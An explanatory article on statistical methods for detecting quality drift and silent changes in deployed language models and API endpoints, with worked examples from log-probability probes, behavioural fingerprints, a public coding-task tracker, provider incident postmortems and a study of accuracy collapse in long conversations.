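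*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this estimate into a monitor that a team can check at every step. The monitor has its own rolling window, because it recomputes $\eta$ from the latest 60 steps. In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200, with one trusted label and 15 unlabelled answers per step. The model's average error rate since launch exceeded the permitted level at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the trusted labels. Better judges gave earlier alarms, and with GPT-4.1 as the judge the alarm came at step 450 on average.

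Much of the remaining delay arises because the monitor tests the average error rate since launch. This is an expanding mean, so a long good period dilutes a new fault. If the error rate in that test had jumped after 200 good steps and stayed at the new level, the average would have taken 80 steps to cross the limit. After 2,000 good steps, the same fault would take 800. Neither figure includes the extra time needed for statistical proof.

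The tutorial for the software library glide, *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, shows the same effect on a simulated assistant. Each week a judge scores 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. The hallucination rate is 28% for the first 15 weeks, then climbs by 35 percentage points over the next 30 weeks. The team wants to know when it exceeds 30%. The weekly rate passes that level in week 18, but the monitor doesn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate is about 55%.

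## Detecting changes in deployed models

A team that uses a model through another company's interface can watch for changes in two ways. It can send the same prompt repeatedly and check whether the outputs still look the same, or it can track how often the model succeeds at its tasks. The first method needs no labels, costs very little and can reveal a replaced model within a day or so. It also uses no evaluator, so a change in the evaluator can't cause a false alarm. However, it doesn't show whether the answers have become better or worse. The task success rate does, but it is much noisier.

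### Tracking token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the 5 to 20 log probabilities returned.

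The numbers vary between identical requests even if nobody has touched the model, because the provider processes requests in batches and on different machines. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages. If $\bar a_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$ over a group of responses, and $n$ tokens appear in the two groups, the statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{new}} - \bar a_i^{\text{old}}\right|$$

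For example, suppose one token's average falls from −0.5 to −0.8 and another's rises from −1.2 to −0.9. Both moved by 0.3, so $S$ is 0.3. As probabilities, these are changes from 61% to 45% and from 30% to 41%.

Noise alone makes $S$ greater than zero, so an observed $S$ has to be compared with the values that noise would produce. In the laboratory, Chauvin and colleagues did this with a permutation test. They pooled the two groups of responses, split the pool at random many times and counted how often a random split gave an $S$ at least as large as the observed one.

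The method was tested on five small open-weight models, with 58 altered versions of each. A randomly chosen altered version gave a larger $S$ than the unaltered model about 92% of the time. The corresponding figure for scoring the model on 100 algebra questions was 88%, and the uncertainty intervals overlap, so the method may be no more accurate. Its main advantage is its lower cost. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

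### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. At each step they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They computed the running mean and standard deviation of $S$ over 100 samples and reported a change if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that mean.

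The second condition is strict, because an $S$ of 1.0 means that the typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The shift in the example above would not have counted. The laboratory test could detect a single step of further training, but the field rule misses most changes that subtle. Like any rule that uses a trailing baseline, it would also miss a change that happened slowly enough.

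The running mean and standard deviation in this rule need to exclude the newest values. After a sudden change, $S$ climbs for 24 hours as new responses fill the newer window. If the 100 reference values include that climb, their standard deviation also grows. Ignoring noise, $S$ would then be 13 standard deviations above the mean after three hours but only 11 after four, so an alarm that hasn't been triggered by then won't be triggered later.

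The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although about six would be expected at the average rate. Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the weights.

No provider confirmed any of these changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four of them about earlier suspected cases. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed cases, nobody can say how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many real changes the rule missed. These numbers can't be calculated from the 12 standard deviations either, because successive values of $S$ share nearly all their responses and needn't follow a normal distribution.

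The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

### Prompts with two equally likely answers

A later method, presented by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, uses only the output text. At temperature zero a model should always choose its most probable token, but for some prompts two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding and batching determine which one the model returns. They call these prompts border inputs. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the model returns the same token every time.

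The monitor finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. It then samples each selected prompt 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. Each later check sends five of these prompts three times each, 15 requests in all, and calculates the total variation distance between the new and old mixes, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in answer frequency.

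Three samples per prompt give a noisy estimate. If two answers are equally likely, three requests all return the same answer a quarter of the time, for a distance of 0.5, and otherwise split two to one, for a distance of 0.17. The expected distance is therefore 0.25 when nothing has changed and 0.5 when the model has settled on one of the two answers. Averaging over five prompts and several days separates the two cases.

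On the same kind of laboratory test, this method distinguished altered from unaltered models about as well as log probabilities did, and it cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that uses only output text did almost as well but cost $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four, which rules out most chance crossings but adds days to the detection delay. Eight endpoints met this condition. A public changelog confirms one of the changes. On 29 January, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Two other cases may reflect a similar switch.

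The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The difference may come from the selection of endpoints, which favoured cheap ones, or from a less strict rule. With so few cases, it could also be partly due to chance.

### Behavioural fingerprints

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, collect much more output per check. One fingerprint consists of 800 short responses to a fixed set of prompts, each converted into a vector of numbers that represents its content. For each prompt, the monitor compares the old responses $X$ with the new responses $Y$ by their energy distance:

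$$2\,E\|X-Y\| - E\|X-X'\| - E\|Y-Y'\|$$

The energy distance is twice the average distance between an old and a new response, minus the average distance between two old responses and the average distance between two new ones. If the old and new responses come from the same distribution, these terms cancel on average.

A permutation test turns the summed distances into a p-value, and the monitor accumulates evidence from successive p-values using the theory behind e-processes. The first fingerprint is the fixed baseline until an alarm, when the latest one replaces it. The monitor therefore can't miss a slow drift the way the log-probability rule can.

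However, if the first fingerprint is unusual by chance, all later p-values will tend to be low. Leshin and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate over long quiet periods.

In controlled tests, the monitor detected changes to the model family, the model version, the software that runs the model and the numerical precision, each on the next hourly fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, because no single comparison was convincing and evidence had to accumulate.

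In live monitoring, the provider Parasail confirmed a detected change, saying it had moved a model to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. Another provider, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm with nearly every fingerprint of one model in November 2025, while the endpoint run by the model's own developer triggered none. The monitor was probably detecting constant variation between DeepInfra's machines, so its alarms there no longer marked the start of a new regime.

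### A different output is not necessarily a worse one

Parasail's users may not have noticed any difference, since the same weights on different hardware usually give answers of similar quality. In one of the 37 cases from the log-probability study, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text. An update that makes a model much better would trigger the same alarm as these changes.

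A probe can also miss a real change. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which leaves the first token unchanged. A company can also change its product without changing the model behind the interface, for example by rewriting the instructions the product sends with each question. A probe that sends "x" straight to the interface would not detect this.

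### Fifty coding tasks a day

MarginLab, which is independent of the large model developers, runs one of the best-known public monitors of task success. Each day it gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and records how many it solves. OpenAI encouraged developers to adopt this benchmark of long, realistic programming tasks after finding fundamental flaws in its predecessor. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Anthropic's quality problems in 2025 prompted MarginLab's monitor.

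*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the change in pass rate that MarginLab requires for significance at the 5% level: 13.8 percentage points for 50 tasks, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. These correspond to a day, a week and four weeks. A similar calculation is easy to do by hand. At a pass rate of 55%, the variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 per task, so the 95% interval for 50 tasks is

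$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2475}{50}} = \pm 0.138$$

The table gives the results for all three windows in percentage points. The last column applies if the tracker runs the same 50 tasks every day, as described below.

| Window | Tasks run | 95% interval | Drop detected 80% of the time | 95% interval, same 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | ±13.8 | 19.7 | ±7.6 |
| Week | 350 | ±5.2 | 7.4 | ±2.9 |
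| Four weeks | 1,400 | ±2.6 | 3.7 | ±1.4 |

For the two longer windows, the simple formula gives slightly wider intervals than the thresholds MarginLab uses. In either case, a true drop equal to the threshold would reach significance only about half the time, so only larger drops can be detected reliably, as the fourth column shows. All these figures assume the baseline is known exactly. If the baseline is a four-week average, the four-week interval widens from 2.6 to 3.7 points.

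If the team tests each day's 50 results at the 5% level, repeated testing gives it a 76% chance of at least one false alarm in four weeks.

MarginLab always uses the latest release of Claude Code and the current top model. This is sensible for a tracker meant to show what users get, but its results also reflect announced changes. A rise in scores after a new model arrives can hide a product fault that began the same week.

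The tracker also records tool calls, running time and token use, which help narrow down the cause of a fall in the pass rate. For example, if tool calls rise as the pass rate falls, the model may be taking more steps on the same tasks.

### Repeating the same tasks

The formula for the interval treats each result as an independent draw with the same chance of success. That is appropriate if the tracker samples new tasks from a large pool every day. If it runs the same 50 tasks each day, the comparison between days has much less variance, because the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change.

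Suppose the model always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 15 and solves each of the other 15 half the time. Its pass rate is 55%, but only those 15 tasks contribute noise. The daily standard error is $\sqrt{15 \times 0.25}/50$, or 3.9 percentage points, instead of 7.0. This gives the narrower intervals in the last column of the table.

The gain applies only to changes on those 50 tasks. An estimate of how well the model would do on programming tasks in general still depends on which 50 the tracker uses. In this example, the choice of tasks alone leaves an uncertainty of ±11.5 points, and running the same tasks for another year wouldn't reduce it. The tracker could also miss a decline in a kind of work that none of the 50 tasks involves.

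Conditions that affect a whole day's results widen the interval instead. If heavy traffic slows the model and many tasks fail together because they run out of time, the true interval is wider than either calculation gives.

### Using one signal to date the other

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap probe to decide when to run a more thorough test. After an alarm, a team would know roughly when an unannounced change might have happened, almost as if it had been announced. If the team had a well-measured pass rate of 55% from before the alarm, a single test on about 150 new tasks would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 45%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At 50 tasks a day, the test would take three days.

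The team would also run far fewer tests. At 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, if the team ran a test at the 5% level after each one, it would falsely report a drop in quality about once every 23 years. With daily tests at the same level, it would do so about 18 times a year. The team would still need some regular tests of task success, because the probe misses changes in the product around the model.

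### Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025

Companies that run their own models also struggle to notice when quality falls. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic introduced the other two faults, both in how its models select tokens, on 25 and 26 August. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

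Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began, and deployed a fix for the misrouting on 4 September. On 12 September it announced in *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its status page, that it had identified all the causes.

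When only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, an average over all requests is almost useless for detecting the problem. If misrouting halves the pass rate of the affected requests from 0.80 to 0.40, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.0032, and the single-look formula requires almost 100,000 scores to detect that. At a share of 16%, the overall pass rate falls by 0.064 and about 250 scores are enough, but all of them would have to come from the short period when the share was that high.

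Separating the scores by server would have made the fault far easier to find. If the pass rate on the wrongly chosen servers was 0.40, an alarm triggered by five or fewer passes in ten scores from those servers would have had an 83% chance of detecting the fault, with a 3% false-alarm probability. Checking many groups of servers would require a stricter threshold. Grouping by user would also have helped, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one misrouted request, a user's next requests were likely to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message.

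The share of traffic was only one reason Anthropic's tests missed the problem. The company writes that its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. It promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and to run them continuously on the systems that serve its users. Running them on those systems is essential for catching a routing fault, because tests on a correctly configured server will never detect it, no matter how many tasks they include.

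Anthropic also knew the date of every change it had made, but when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, its engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The second set of problems affected the product and left the model interface alone. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

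| Change | Began | Ended | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | Users who kept the default, which was most of them |
| Fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | Users of three models |

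Anthropic does not report what shares of traffic were affected. It began investigating in early March but again found the reports hard to distinguish from normal feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems.

The reasons differ for each change. The first was a lower reasoning setting, which Anthropic accepted for its faster answers even though its tests had shown slightly worse results. The company explained the new default in the product but misjudged its effect on users. The second change was a programming error that appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. An automated benchmark that runs each task from start to finish without a long pause would never trigger it.

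The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the effect only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, a tracker running 50 fresh tasks a day with a baseline pass rate of 55% would need about 43 days to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The instruction was in place for four days. Over that period, the tracker's 95% interval would have been ±6.9 points, or ±3.8 points in the example with repeated tasks.

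The interface was unaffected, so a probe that sent its own prompts directly to the model would not have detected any of the three. MarginLab's method was better suited to the first and third because it runs Claude Code itself. However, Anthropic says users' reports helped it find the faults in both years. These reports are biased and noisy, but they cover situations that a fixed set of tasks leaves out.

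### Records and guidance

In 2025, NIST held three workshops with practitioners and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI systems after release. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), proposes categories of monitoring and sets out gaps, barriers and open questions. It quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods.

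According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the difficulties in the report include detecting model drift, collecting reliable ground truth and managing logs scattered across many systems. The misrouting at Anthropic shows why managing these logs is important. A team can calculate a pass rate for each server only if its records connect each score with the server that produced the answer.

### When quality collapses within one conversation

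A deployed model can also fail because a conversation gets long, even when neither the model nor the product has changed. Şenol tested this with 100-turn dialogues in which a user reports events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asks a question at every turn. A program computes the exact answer to each question. Şenol ran 30 of these dialogues with each of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

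With the full conversation in view, the models answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly, but only about 10% of those after turn 20. Accuracy fell even in dialogues whose questions never became harder. In those dialogues, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 10% and 14% with the full conversation, and between 82% and 86% when the models received a correct summary of the current state instead. The summary shortens the input, removes earlier mistakes and supplies correct facts, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters most.

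The models are not among the strongest available, and Şenol notes that a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, was too accurate for the test even on the hardest questions. The speed of the collapse may therefore not apply to current leading models, but the difficulty it creates for a monitor applies more generally.

Şenol's main monitor averaged the last 20 turns and ignored the first 20 of these averages as a warm-up, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, when accuracy had long since collapsed. The accuracy figures for GPT-4o-mini imply that the first full window averaged about 0.34, and that the averages then fell to about 0.1 during the warm-up. A monitor that sets its baseline from this period will treat the collapsed accuracy as normal.

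A fixed baseline from elsewhere would avoid this. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the summary was 0.65 over turns 21 to 100. If turns were independent, a model with that accuracy would give nine or fewer correct answers in a window of 20 about 5% of the time. In a collapsing dialogue, the first full window would have that few about 90% of the time. But this requires test dialogues with known answers, and a team doesn't have known answers for its users' real conversations.

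Şenol therefore also tried signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answers, but they were misleading. One was stability, the similarity between repeated responses to the same turn. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08. Logical coherence, which measures whether neighbouring steps of reasoning contradict each other, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. If the conversation history contains the wrong stock level, a model can reason from it consistently and will give much the same wrong answer every time.

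Şenol also scheduled changes in difficulty from turn 34 and tried to detect them in the dialogues with summaries, where no collapse interfered. The first change came before the main monitor could raise an alarm. A CUSUM on accuracy, using rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, detected changes in 6 of the 18 Llama dialogues that had them and 1 of the 18 for Gemma.

ADWIN never raised an alarm because Şenol's implementation left out the variance term in its cut value. If the program fell back on ADWIN's most cautious rule, which assumes the largest possible variance, that would explain the missing alarms. At an error level of 5%, the rule requires the means of the two halves of a 100-turn stream to differ by 0.42 before it raises an alarm, and the scheduled changes were between 0.1 and 0.3. Correcting the formula didn't change the study's conclusions, so the bug wasn't the main obstacle.

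Removing the warm-up helped more. A CUSUM that used turns 1 to 30 as its baseline detected an artificial shift of 0.3 at turn 31 within three turns in 45% of simulated streams, and a shift of 0.5 in nearly all of them. The main monitor detected none within that time. On real dialogues, however, thresholds that produced no false alarms in 12 unchanged GPT-4o-mini dialogues produced 3 in 12 unchanged Llama dialogues.

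Pooling dialogues was the most promising remedy, and it greatly reduced the smallest detectable drop in Şenol's simulations. When Şenol pooled six real dialogues at a time, a CUSUM on accuracy detected all three kinds of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. It raised a false alarm on one of the two unchanged groups for Gemma and on neither of the two for Llama, but these are too few groups to estimate a false-alarm rate.
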